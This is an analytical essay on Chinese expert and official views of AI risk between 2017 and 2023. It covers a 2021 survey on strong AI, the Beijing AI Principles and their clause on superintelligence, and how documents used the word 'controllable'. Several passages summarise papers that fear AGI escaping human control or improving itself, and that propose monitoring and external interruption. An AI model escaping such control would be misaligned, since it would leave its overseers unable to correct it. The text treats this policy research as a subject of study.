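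The Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (July 2017) printed an exchange about a prediction the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari had made in Beijing, that inorganic beings would gradually replace organic humans. Yu Hai, a speaker at the newspaper's forum, replied that the prediction makes sense only if the inorganic beings are conscious. He said they might predict what people like, but would never understand why people love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Yu could not rule out that inventors would one day give a machine a "heart", but he trusted future generations not to let their own creation destroy them.

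Some scholars thought the whole question misplaced. In *“Weak AI” is Likely to Never Become “Strong AI”*, a paper from Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, Bin Liu (2021) doubted that the current line of research would ever lead to AGI, and asked what weak AI is good for if it does not. Yuan took a Marxist approach in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, arguing that the benefits and dangers of AI come from its use, which depends on a society's mode of production. A reader who accepts this will worry far more about who owns AI than about the goals AI might have.

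These replies are evidence of a real debate, since people don't argue against a fear that no one holds. They also show that the views of Huang or Zhao are not a reliable guide to what Chinese scholars in general thought.

### A survey from the summer of 2021

The best numerical evidence comes from a survey that Zeng Yi and his colleague Sun Kang ran between 18 May and 14 July 2021 and published in March 2023. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* uses "strong AI" to cover both human-level AI and superintelligence. Zeng and Sun received 1,049 questionnaires, of which 1,032 were valid. About 29 per cent of the respondents were AI scholars or developers, 27 per cent came from other natural sciences, 5 per cent were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and 38 per cent had other occupations. Sixty-three respondents held honours, such as fellowships, from BAAI or one of three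 Chinese learned societies.

| Respondents who agreed that | All (per cent) | With academic honours (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68 | 72 |
| Strong AI should be developed | 77 | 79 |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | 69 | 69 |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI | 69 | 76 |

Of all respondents, 68.41 per cent saw an existential risk and 77.13 per cent favoured development. The two figures add up to 145.54 per cent, so at least 45 in every 100 respondents must have held both opinions. Holding both can be consistent. The question about risk did not specify a probability, so respondents could answer yes whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred or nine in ten. Most did not expect strong AI within ten years, which would leave time to prepare. Many also hoped for large gains in productivity,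 and most believed that people and machines could live together, as the table shows. Liu and colleagues combined the same two opinions when they warned of catastrophe by default and then explained how to build AGI safely.

Zeng and Sun asked respondents to describe the risks in their own words, and the most common answer was that strong AI might be uncontrollable. Some feared that it would challenge or destroy humanity. Respondents also mentioned unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor. So not all of the 68 per cent took "existential risk" to mean something milder, such as losing their jobs.

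The percentages are much less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Zeng and Sun put the questionnaire online and shared it through friend groups and posts on WeChat. Anyone who saw it could answer, and nobody knows how many people saw it and did not. For example, if 40 out of 100 AI researchers regard strong AI as an existential risk, and 30 per cent of them answer but only 10 per cent of the rest do, then 12 worried and 6 unworried researchers take part. The survey would then show 67 per cent concern when the true figure is 40. The error could also run in the other direction, since enthusiasts for strong AI have their own reasons to answer. More replies would not correct either distortion. Sharing the questionnaire through friend groups adds another bias, because people who know researchers in AI ethics are more likely than others to have thought about the subject.

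AI researchers made up less than a third of the sample, so the overall figure does not describe their views. Zeng and Sun found that people outside AI were more convinced of the risk than people in the field.

The 63 respondents with honours are more informative in one way, because they were invited through BAAI and the learned societies. Zeng and Sun report that 72.13 per cent of them saw an existential risk. That matches 44 out of 61 answers, which would mean that two people skipped the question, as the rules allowed. Even in a random sample of 61, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, so their answers do not differ reliably from the other respondents'. It is unclear how many experts declined the invitation.

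If the figure of 44 is right, at least that many Chinese researchers with professional honours believed in mid-2021 that strong AI threatened human existence. They answered anonymously, so none of them could gain a reputation for foresight. This suggests that the worry was not confined to a handful of eccentrics. It is compatible with Lao Mein's low guess at the number of AI-safety jobs in China, because researchers can believe AI threatens human existence and still work on something else, such as image recognition. The result had not been published before ChatGPT's release, so it is evidence of how much concern existed, but Western observers cannot be said to have overlooked it at the time.

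### What it would take to measure the concern

The writings are also a biased sample, because people found most of them by searching for expressions of concern. Wasil and Durgin searched for Chinese terms such as "existential risk" and favoured prominent speakers. They say their selection is not systematic and attribute fears about existential risk to an "influential minority" of scholars. Singer and colleagues likewise begin their history with a small group. Both descriptions are compatible with the survey, since far more people will agree with a warning when asked than will write one.

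A representative survey would have to start from a complete list of the relevant people, for example everyone at a Chinese institution who had published at a major AI conference in the previous two years. The researchers would draw names at random, report how many people refused, and follow up with some of those who refused to see whether their views differed. They would also need to ask how probable respondents considered a catastrophe and how they ranked it against dangers such as unemployment or surveillance, because a simple yes would not show much about their priorities. With about 1,000 answers, the margin of error would be roughly three percentage points. Nobody can now carry out such a survey for 2021, but researchers could still take a random sample of AI papers from Chinese journals of those years and count how many mentioned loss of control.

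## The Beijing AI Principles of 2019

In May 2019 a group of Chinese institutions signed the Beijing AI Principles, whereas the essays, the 2021 paper and the survey record the views of individuals. The last of the fifteen principles is a sentence about the risks of superintelligence. BAAI published the text in both Chinese and English, so foreign readers could find it without a translator or specialist.

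### Where the clause came from

Zeng Yi, who led the drafting, had co-written a survey of existing AI principles five months earlier. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 sets, nearly all of them from outside China. Zeng and his coauthors chose keywords for ten topics, such as privacy, fairness and safety, and used a language model to add words of similar meaning. They counted a set as covering a topic if it contained any of these words. One of the topics was AGI and superintelligence, which most of the 27 sets did not cover.

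Zeng and colleagues argued that companies and academics should take safety more seriously. They also recommended that future principles include long-term planning for AGI and superintelligence, so that people could prepare for the risks, and that they aim at harmony between people and future AI, treating both as "cognitive living systems". All three ideas reappear in the Beijing text. A MOST research centre supported the study, so the ministry had helped pay for a recommendation to plan for superintelligence, though its officials may not have agreed with it.

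This history makes it less likely that somebody added the clause at the last minute to impress foreigners. It also makes the clause better evidence of Zeng's views than of the endorsers' views.

### Who stood behind the text

BAAI released the principles with the backing of two universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* web page lists the Institute of Automation, where Zeng works, as one of the two institutes.

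TechNode lists three of the league's members, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, as individual endorsers, but the principles' web page mentions only the league. An industry body's signature does not show that any member company's management had considered a clause on superintelligence.

The government's role is less clear. Packt Hub's *Following EU, China releases AI Principles* describes BAAI as backed by both the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government. TechNode inferred that the ministry had very likely approved the text. In an essay for the innovation foundation Nesta, Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, counts the principles among documents with government endorsement and describes the drafting as a consultation with several groups.

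TechNode, like New America, dates the release to 28 May, but the principles themselves are dated 25 May. The earlier date must be right for the launch, because China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019), a Xinhua report last updated on Sunday 26 May, says the text was unveiled on Saturday. A regional China Daily site carried the same report on 28 May, also dating the launch to the 25th. English-language writers may have taken the later date from a web posting, but none of them explains it.

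### The fifteen principles

Seven principles concern research and development. AI should do good for people and the environment. It should serve humanity, which includes respecting privacy, dignity, freedom and rights. Developers should consider the ethical, legal and social effects of their products and take concrete steps to reduce the risks. They should keep making their systems more reliable and controllable. They should make systems as fair, transparent and accountable as possible, and design them to benefit people who are easily neglected. The last principle encourages open platforms, so that no company monopolises data.

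Three of the principles cover the use of AI. Users should know enough about a system to operate it as its designers intended. The people it affects should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data if something unexpected happens. Education should help them adapt psychologically and technically.

In the five principles on governance, the drafters first advise caution about applications that could displace many workers, then call for cooperation across disciplines and borders. They want governments and others to revise their rules as the technology changes, without holding back useful applications or letting harmful ones through. They also call for more detailed guidelines to be written for particular fields and put into practice. The fifteenth and last principle is about long-term planning.

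The Beijing AI Principles mostly resemble Western principles from the same years. Three of the fifteen bear on catastrophic risk.

"Control Risks" calls for continuous work on the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems, to protect data, the system itself and its surroundings. The principle applies to hospital software as much as to AGI research, and it does not mention systems that resist correction. The principles do not define "controllability", but Zeng's 2018 keyword lists place the word under safety, alongside "human control", testing and verification. He probably meant control over how machines behave, rather than over foreign suppliers or online content.

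"Harmony and Cooperation" calls for worldwide cooperation on governance "so as to avoid malicious AI race". A race is dangerous even without malice, because a laboratory that stops to test a powerful system may fall behind its rivals, so each has a reason to test less than it would like. The Beijing text does not explain this or identify who is racing. In 2018, Zeng and colleagues had noted that other drafters used "race" for competition between researchers and between nations, and Zeng may have meant both.

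The same principle contains an odd phrase, "Optimizing Symbiosis". Zeng explained to Gal's readers that it comes from the idea of harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which forms of life evolve together without competing, and that it applies especially to people and machines. This hopeful picture fits the survey Zeng later ran with Sun Kang, which asked whether humans and strong AI could live together harmoniously.

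"Long-term Planning" consists of two sentences. The first calls for encouraging continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". The second says that "strategic designs should be considered" so that AI will always benefit society and nature. Augmented intelligence usually means tools that extend what a person can do, so the list ranges from quite ordinary tools to a machine that surpasses everyone. Neither sentence specifies the risks. A reader could think of unemployment, although that would be a strange reason to single out superintelligence.

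The Chinese version seems to have been much the same as the English. The blogger greentfrapp, who worked from the Chinese, saw no significant differences apart from some mistranslations (*Beijing's AI Principles*, 2019).

### Asilomar and the OECD

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference in California and deal with superintelligence at greater length. Five of the 23 principles appear under the heading "Longer-term Issues". One requires planning and mitigation for "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. Another requires strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly. A third would permit the development of superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity rather than "one state or organization".

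The Beijing text is much milder. It places no condition on developers and does not mention extinction, catastrophe or self-improvement. Zeng knew the Asilomar wording well, since it was the first of the 27 sets he had compared. He and his colleagues had cited it in their paper when they called self-improvement in an advanced AI system "a trait we should be very cautious about". The institutions that endorsed the Beijing text may have insisted on leaving this warning out, or Zeng may never have proposed it.

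The Asilomar principles are also more specific than the Beijing principles about AI races. They call for teams developing AI to cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety standards, and they address an arms race in autonomous weapons separately.

Three days before the Beijing launch, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). None of its five principles mentions AGI or superintelligence. Under these principles, AI systems should be safe throughout their life, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and people should keep the capacity to make decisions where appropriate. The OECD defines an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", whereas Huang Tiejun's co-authors worried about a machine with objectives of its own, so it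 would be a stretch to apply the principles to a superintelligence.

According to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019), 42 countries signed the OECD principles, including the United States but not China. In the last week of May 2019, a Chinese research institute was therefore more open about superintelligence than those 42 governments had been in the OECD principles, though less open than participants at the Asilomar conference in California had been two years earlier. Gal calls the long-term outlook of the Beijing principles unique among global principles, which is true only if the Asilomar principles are excluded.

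### How much weight the clause can bear

One reason to take the clause seriously is its wording. Many official Chinese phrases about control are ambiguous about what the speaker fears, but "superintelligence" is much less ambiguous. The subject is also more prominent in the document than one principle in fifteen suggests, because the preamble lists long-term planning as one of the five activities covered, alongside research, development, use and governance.

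The clause requires very little by comparison. It does not specify who should do the research or pay for it, and the endorsers could carry on as before without violating it. The OECD's text is not binding either, but it instructs a committee to monitor how countries carry it out and to report back after five years. The Asilomar principles are no more enforceable than Beijing's, but a laboratory that raced to build a self-improving system would plainly be breaking them, while it is hard to think of anything a laboratory could do that would break the Beijing clause.

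Zeng told Xinhua that the principles reflected a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society", and the blogger greentfrapp took the official English translation as a sign that BAAI was writing for foreigners. If so, BAAI would presumably have wanted credit abroad for its foresight. But Xinhua's English report on the launch left out both superintelligence and the race, and instead covered privacy, inclusiveness, jobs and the avoidance of ethical and legal risks. Whoever wrote the report apparently did not see the principles' last clause as a selling point, or as particularly important.

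Two universities and an industry league in Beijing were willing to endorse a text that mentioned superintelligence, so they evidently considered the subject respectable. Their endorsement is some evidence against the claim that such ideas carried a heavy professional penalty in China, but it is weak evidence that the signatories were worried.

### What followed

If the clause had led directly to a research programme, BAAI would have been the natural place for it. By December 2019 Zeng was director of BAAI's Research Center on AI Ethics and Safety, according to a University of Tokyo lecture notice, *イ・ゼン教授講演会「中国のAI原則」* (2019). But the centre may be older than the principles, since Xinhua's report on their launch called Zeng "BAAI director", probably a shortened form of this title.

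Zeng kept working on the subject. In his Tokyo lecture, held in a room with places for thirty people, he planned to discuss how the risks of AGI depend on whether it is built from data or from mechanisms of intelligence, and to present principles for AGI and superintelligence. Audience members asked him how Chinese industry and academia had responded to the AI principles, and whether AGI was feasible.

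A month earlier, on 4 November 2019, Zeng had launched the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance with Huw Price of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The deputy director of BAAI attended, as did an official from the MOST research centre that had supported Zeng's 2018 study. The new centre's account of the launch does not mention the Beijing principles. The centre's listed activities up to 2021 include workshops on trust between cultures, a talk on fairness in machine learning, a translation series and a joint paper on obstacles to cooperation. These fit the principles' call for "Harmony and Cooperation" fairly well, but none of their titles refers to AGI or superintelligence.

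Zeng's later positions come closer to the fifteenth principle. The encyclopedia entry *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)* names him as founding director of a Center for Long-term AI. A conference biography, SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), also lists the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Superalignment" is a recent word for aligning AI that is more capable than people with human aims, so the laboratory's name matches much of the fifteenth principle. The biography does not present any of this as a result of the principles, and ChatGPT's release in the meantime would be reason enough to found such a laboratory.

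The 2021 paper by Liu Yuqing, Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and others best fits the clause requesting research on the risks of AGI, but the Chinese Academy of Engineering paid for it. There is continuity in the people involved, above all Zeng, though it is much harder to find money or staff committed because of the clause.

### The Governance Principles of June 2019

On 17 June, 23 days after the Beijing launch, the MOST expert committee published its Governance Principles. Zeng and Huang both sat on the committee, which had more official standing than BAAI. Zhang (2019) wrote in the China Daily article *New principles in place for future AI growth* that the principles would serve as a framework for "scientists and lawmakers".

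The Governance Principles contain neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence", but the eighth principle, on "agile governance", contains something close. New America translates its last sentence as a call to research and anticipate "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", which could refer to the gradual improvement of existing systems. The committee's Chinese original (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, 2019) has *weilai geng gaoji rengong zhineng* (未来更高级人工智能), "more advanced AI of the future", where "future" describes the AI rather than the risks. An English version on the website of Zeng's institute (Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2019) is clumsier but closer to the Chinese, with "higher level of AI in the future".

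The sentence is structured like the fifteenth Beijing principle. Both call for continuous research on potential risks and end with the hope that AI will always be beneficial. Zeng was in both groups, so a common origin is likely, but the committee did not necessarily copy from BAAI. The science minister had said in May that the committee was already drafting, so the two texts were probably being prepared at the same time.

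| Text | Issued by | Names superintelligence? | On more advanced AI | On a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Future of Life Institute, after an expert conference | Yes | Strict controls on self-improving systems; superintelligence only for the good of all | Cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety; avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons |
| OECD principles, 22 May 2019 | OECD, with 42 countries signing | No | Nothing specific | Nothing |
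| Beijing AI Principles, 25 May 2019 | BAAI, with universities, institutes and an industry league | Yes | Encourage research; consider strategic designs | Avoid a "malicious AI race" |
| Governance Principles, 17 June 2019 | MOST expert committee | No | Research and anticipate the risks | Nothing |

The committee's wording is vaguer than BAAI's about the AI systems concerned but firmer about research. The Beijing AI Principles ask people to "encourage" research, while the committee tells them to carry it out and to anticipate the risks. The committee also doesn't mention an AI race. It calls instead for international dialogue "with full respect for each country's principles and practices", which is closer to the usual language of Chinese diplomacy.

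A fair comparison pairs the Beijing principles with Asilomar, since both came from experts, and the Governance Principles, which came from a ministry's advisers, with the OECD's five principles, which came from governments. The Beijing principles are weaker than Asilomar on superintelligence. The Governance Principles refer to future kinds of AI, while the OECD's five principles do not. Neither comparison suggests that Chinese institutions in 2019 were especially indifferent to the future of AI or especially alarmed by it.

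Officials preferred the committee's Governance Principles. Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke when BAAI opened its annual conference in Beijing on 31 October 2019. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019) reports that he cited the Governance Principles as a sign of China's basic attitude to developing AI responsibly. Searching them for "AGI" or "superintelligence", as Zeng had searched the 27 other texts, would have suggested that they did not address the subject.

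## What "controllable" meant in official documents

The Beijing AI Principles mention superintelligence, which is unusual for an official or semi-official Chinese text of the period. Officials more often wrote that AI should be *anquan* (safe or secure) and *kekong* (controllable). Whether they were expressing a fear that AI would escape human control depends largely on what they meant by those two words.

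### Safety, security and the translator's choice

*Anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so even official English texts can translate it differently without either being wrong. In September 2024 the standards committee TC260 issued a framework on the risks of AI, whose English version is titled *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). *Landscape of AI Security Standards in China* (2025), published by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, calls the same document the "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework".

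A translator has to choose between "safety" and "security" each time the word comes up. In a note to the English edition of TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper* (2019), the translator explains that "security" suited most of the text better and was the default in every debatable case. An English reader might conclude from the wording that the committee cared more about hackers than accidents, but the translator chose that wording. Sheehan avoids the problem by writing "safety/security" wherever the context does not make the meaning clear.

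Chinese authors make the same choice when they translate their own work. Liu and colleagues used "security risks" in the English title of their 2021 paper on AGI, although much of the paper is about a machine that its makers can no longer control, which English-speaking researchers would call a safety problem.

*Kekong* is vague in a different way. It joins a word for "can" to a word for "control" without specifying who controls what. Official writers applied it to at least three things.

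The first is a system's **behaviour**. A controllable system in this sense is one that people can predict, correct and switch off.

The second sense concerns the **supply chain**. The usual phrase is *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), translated as "indigenous and controllable" or "independent and controllable". If a Chinese ministry runs its computers on American chips, the technology is under somebody else's control even if it works perfectly, because the US government can cut off the supply and the ministry may be unable to check the chips for hidden flaws.

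The third sense concerns **content and social effects**. AI is controllable in this sense if it does not spread posts the authorities dislike, put too many people out of work or otherwise disrupt public order.

The political and safety meanings of "controllable" overlap in practice. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a pair of commentaries by Arcesati and Creemers from April 2024, describes technical standards meant to stop chatbots from giving politically undesirable answers. To meet such a standard, a company has to control how its model behaves. The engineering may be much the same as for preventing a catastrophe, even though the officials who require it are worried about political content.

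### A test for each meaning

To tell the meanings apart, it helps to look at the words around the phrase, the body that issued the text, and the measures the text calls for.

| What is to be controlled | Typical words nearby | Likely issuer | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system's behaviour | Autonomy, unforeseen decisions, black boxes, human intervention | Scientists, ethics committees, drafters of technical standards | Testing, monitoring, interruption, careful choice of the system's goals |
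| The supply chain | Chips, core technologies, bottlenecks, independent innovation | Industry officials and their think tanks | Domestic research, replacement of foreign parts |
| Content and social effects | Public opinion, stability, employment, privacy | Internet regulator, government planners | Review of content, registration of algorithms, retraining of workers |

The measures in a document are the best clue to what it meant by "controllable". A drafter can copy a leader's phrase without thinking about it, but the kind of work a measure requires shows what the drafter was worried about. The issuer is the weakest clue, since every ministry repeats the leadership's vocabulary.

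### The State Council plan and Xi's formula

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) uses the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" once and similar wording twice more. The translators wrote "safe" in the first passage and "secure" in the other two, although the Chinese word is probably *anquan* in all three.

The first passage comes in a paragraph about the uncertainties of AI. The State Council lists changes in employment, effects on law and social theory, violations of privacy, and challenges to international relations, then asks officials to minimise risk and "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". None of the listed worries is about a machine that people cannot stop. The State Council wants to control the *development* of AI, which a government can steer with subsidies and rules. "Controllable" here has the third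 meaning, control of social effects.

The second passage is part of a summary of industrial strategy. The State Council wants theory to lead the way, China to occupy the "technological commanding heights", and applications to be "secure and controllable". Elsewhere, the plan says that China lags in core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips. "Controllable" therefore most naturally refers to the supply chain, though the sentence is too short to rule out other meanings.

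The third passage is harder to classify. In a section on supervision, the State Council begins with national security and the protection of secrets, then sets priorities for keeping AI within a "secure and controllable" range, with employment as the near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one. These priorities are again about society, but the same paragraph also addresses the behaviour of machines. It requires methods for testing AI systems and asks evaluators to consider their complexity, uncertainty and interpretability. The plan also sets a 2025 deadline for China to be able to assess and control AI *anquan*.

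The State Council comes closer to the fear of losing control when it calls in the plan for international study of common problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". In Marxist writing, alienation means that the things people make come to dominate them, so the drafters may have been thinking of robots that turn against their makers. But they do not explain the phrase, and they ask only for research and cooperation.

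At a Politburo study session in 2018, Xi Jinping called on officials to identify the potential risks of AI and guard against them, to protect "the interests of the people and national security", and to ensure that AI was *anquan*, reliable and controllable. TC260 quotes him in the preface to its white paper. The measures he called for are too general to show what he meant by "controllable". The only specific clue is the mention of national security, which suggests that he was referring to the state's position rather than to machines.

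Gao Wen, the only scientist to have taught the Politburo about AI, presumably led that session, three years before he co-wrote the 2021 paper on AGI. The leaders may have had a chance to hear about loss of control from a scientist they trusted, but Xi's sentence does not show that they did.

### A standards paper on machines that decide for themselves

Technical drafters were already more explicit by early 2018. More than thirty companies and academic bodies contributed to the Standards Administration of China's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization* (2018). The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a think tank under the industry ministry, oversaw the work and posted the text on its website on 24 January 2018, according to the notes to another translation of it, CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018).

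In the chapter on *anquan*, the drafters start from the fact that an AI system, once running, makes decisions without further instructions from a controller. Some of these decisions "may have unforeseen consequences for humanity", and the designers may be unable to predict them. Nuclear technology is easier to supervise because it requires large installations, but anyone with the right skills can make an AI program on an ordinary computer, and nobody can easily trace where it spreads. The drafters conclude that regulators have to find another way to control AI, since the traditional means are not available.

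The comparison with nuclear technology concerns control over who can obtain a dangerous technology, which the three meanings do not quite cover. The drafters then write that an AI system pursues the goals its designers set at the start, so those goals must agree with the interests and morals of most people. The system can then make relatively safe decisions even in circumstances nobody planned for. AI safety researchers call this the alignment problem.

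In the white paper, "controllable" appears to mean that a system's behaviour can be controlled. The surrounding words indicate this, as do the fact that standards drafters wrote them and the proposed remedy of choosing the system's goals. Concordia AI's October 2023 survey quotes another passage that supports this reading, where the drafters require regulation and assessment of AI systems that "may constitute threats to humans".

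The white paper is limited evidence of concern about superintelligence. The danger in this chapter does not depend on a machine smarter than people, and could come from a badly designed driverless car. Most of the practical advice concerns legal liability and common international rules. The white paper also complains about China's lag in algorithms and high-end chips, as the State Council had, but it does so in a separate discussion of industrial standards and does not call the lag a problem of control.

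### Tan Tieniu's lecture to the legislature

A single speaker could use "control" in different senses within an hour. Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured on AI in 2018 to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, mentions control in at least three places.

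Tan first lists social problems that AI may cause. In the English translation, the list starts with "loss of control over security", then gives the loss of legal precision, moral standards, ethical order and privacy. He was evidently thinking of law and public order, because his examples are a proposal in the European Parliament to give robots legal status, Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a robot, driverless cars and discrimination by algorithms. Out of context, the first item could be mistaken for a warning about runaway machines.

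In his discussion of industry, Tan notes that Google, IBM, Microsoft and Facebook have the advantage in chips, operating systems and cloud services, then urges China to build an "independent and controllable" innovation ecosystem. He calls the American ban on sales to the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE a disaster that China must not repeat, and he wants the country to produce its own core components, high-end systems and basic theory. This context strongly suggests that "controllable" here refers to control over the supply chain.

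In his advice on legislation, Tan says that China must first ensure AI's "secure, controllable, and reliable development". He then mentions the Asilomar AI Principles and the founding of OpenAI as foreign efforts to make AI friendly to humanity. This connects the official formula with texts about advanced AI, but Tan cites these efforts to show that China is behind in regulation, and the measures he requests are legislative research and an open system of supervision.

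Tan did not share the fear of superintelligence. He told the legislators that some people mistakenly believe robots will rule the world within thirty years and enslave humans. He wanted scientists to correct these ideas because they could harm the development of AI, and he said general AI was only in its starting phase. Tan used the word "controllable" repeatedly in the lecture, but he presented loss of control mainly as a popular misconception.

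### Two white papers on *anquan*

CAICT, the industry ministry's larger think tank, used "controllable" in yet more ways in a white paper. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, published excerpts in English in February 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper* (2019). In these excerpts, CAICT calls for research aimed at the "secure and controllable" development of sensors, smart chips and basic algorithms, to solve the "stranglehold" problem at the foundations of China's AI industry. A "stranglehold" is a point at which a foreign supplier could stop production. CAICT also wants a "controllable ecology", by which it means more investment at the industry's bottlenecks.

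Elsewhere CAICT uses "controllable" in the social sense, asking regulators to keep the impact of new technology on industry and society "within the controllable range". It uses *anquan* just as broadly, to cover both the risks of AI and the use of AI as an instrument of security. It lists censorship of harmful content and monitoring of public opinion among the useful applications, and threats to the "political system" among the risks. Readers who expect *anquan* to mean the security of the Party will find plenty of support in these examples.

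CAICT uses "controllable" mostly for chips, industry and society, and discusses the behaviour of machines in other terms. It lists black-box algorithms among the risks, recommends making AI more consistent with human values, and warns against an arms race between countries. The word "controllable" alone is therefore a poor guide to which parts of the text are about dangerous machines.

The TC260 white paper deals more directly with AI systems. TC260 states in the preface that the paper focuses mainly on the *anquan* of AI itself, as opposed to the use of AI for police work or censorship. A working group on data security organised the drafting, and 29 institutions took part, including Huawei, Tencent, Tsinghua University, IBM's Chinese subsidiary and the Institute of Automation, where Zeng Yi works. The text is dated October 2019, and SESEC (2020) gives 27 December as the official release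 date.

Concordia AI's survey highlights a national standards committee's passage on the dangers of algorithms. According to the passage, "emergence", the appearance of abilities that nobody designed, can make a black box even harder to understand, and "autonomy" can lead algorithms to "self-improvement". The committee listed self-improvement as a risk more than a year before the AGI paper by Liu, Huang, Gao and others.

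The drafters may still have meant only the modest kind of self-improvement seen when a program that recommends videos learns from its users. The committee also did not make the subject a priority. Its proposed system of standards has headings for data and models, technologies, management, testing and products, but none for self-improvement or human control. The other AI dangers the committee lists are mostly familiar from computer security, such as new kinds of attack, leaks of private data and weak infrastructure.

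### A paper on runaway machines under an industrial heading

The official phrase can badly mislead readers, as the 2021 AGI paper shows. Liu and colleagues published it in a group of articles headed, in translation, "Strategic research on the *anquan* and *zizhu kekong* development of new-generation AI", which is also the name of the consulting project that paid for the work. A China specialist skimming the contents page could reasonably have expected an article about chips.

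The paper is largely about control of behaviour. One of the three sources of danger it lists is the "uncontrollability of autonomous consciousness", *zizhu yishi de bukekongxing*. This phrase contains both halves of the official phrase, *zizhu* and *kekong*. But *zizhu* in the heading refers to China's independence, which the drafters of the project wanted to increase, while in the paper it refers to the independence of the machine, which Liu and colleagues feared.

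The measures Liu and colleagues propose show that they were concerned with control over an AGI rather than independence from American suppliers. They want to be able to monitor an AGI and interrupt it from outside, which no domestic chip would make possible. They also praise CUDA and cuDNN, software from the American company Nvidia, as examples of useful standardisation, without mentioning that Chinese researchers depended on Nvidia. Someone worried about American suppliers would hardly have left that out. The industrial theme appears only in a brief warning about malicious third-party components, which does not distinguish foreign from Chinese ones, and a call to train home-grown specialists.

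The heading probably came with the funding, and it was broad enough to let the researchers write about a subject that interested them. Researchers in other countries also describe their work in their funders' preferred terms. A Western analyst who dismissed every Chinese text about "indigenous and controllable" AI as industrial policy would have missed one of the strongest early warnings. It would be equally wrong to read the phrase in other documents as a sign of concern about AGI. When Tan called for an ecosystem that his translators describe as "independent and controllable", he was talking about dependence on American suppliers.

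### "Always under human control"

The wording became much clearer in September 2021, when the MOST expert committee published its Ethical Norms. One of the six norms includes a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Unlike *kekong*, this phrase specifies who should have control. That rules out the supply-chain reading, because control by Nvidia's engineers would still be human control. The censorship reading also fits poorly, because a recommendation algorithm that spreads forbidden posts at its owner's request is under human control, though not the government's.

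The drafters could have written this clause without believing in superintelligence. Doctors and judges also want the final word over a computer's advice, and "always under human control" would cover that. The word "always" suggests that the committee was thinking of future systems as well as present ones. In June 2019 the same committee had called for research on the risks of more advanced AI, and the Ethical Norms could build on that.

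In October 2023, Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's position on international governance. According to Sheehan, it includes a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", almost the same wording as the committee's. Officials in any ministry could now cite the Party leader for a principle that had previously come only from one ministry's advisers.

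Readers differ in how much prominence they give the clause. SESEC summarises the Initiative's treatment of AI "security" as balancing development with security and protecting privacy and personal data, and does not mention human control. SESEC advises on standards and Sheehan studies China's approach to AI safety, so each has picked out what matters in their own field. The Initiative was also written for foreign governments, many of which were discussing loss of control by then, so it is weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders told one another.

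### How far Sheehan's reading holds

Sheehan thinks the leaders' formula referred to national security and sovereign control, not to the technical safety of AI systems. This reading fits the State Council's 2017 plan and Xi's 2018 remarks better than the alternative, although two of the plan's three passages are as much about jobs, privacy and ethics as about sovereignty. Arcesati and Creemers describe similar priorities. Creemers writes that the authorities put risk management first where undesirable content or national security problems might threaten the regime, and that they also want AI to make China more self-sufficient. Creemers, who helped translate the 2017 plan, traces the leadership's anxiety about public opinion back to at least 1989.

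This reading does not apply to the people who drafted standards and ethical norms. CESI's contributors wrote in January 2018 about machines that decide without a controller, TC260's contributors raised AI self-improvement in 2019, and the ministry's advisers asked for permanent human control in 2021. Sheehan calls the 2021 request the first hint that specific concerns about advanced AI were entering policy discussion. If white papers from state standards bodies count as policy discussion, the first hints came more than three years earlier.

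These passages may not deserve much weight. A white paper by several dozen contributors collects everything that any of them considered relevant, and a sentence in chapter three doesn't show that a minister had read it. The case for discounting Chinese statements of concern depends on the claim that officials who spoke of control usually meant political or national security. That claim fairly describes CAICT and the leadership before 2023, but it is less accurate for the technical bodies below them. Western analysts who knew only Xi's formula had reason to be unimpressed, but the standards papers show that some official writing did discuss control of machines.

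### The Bletchley Declaration

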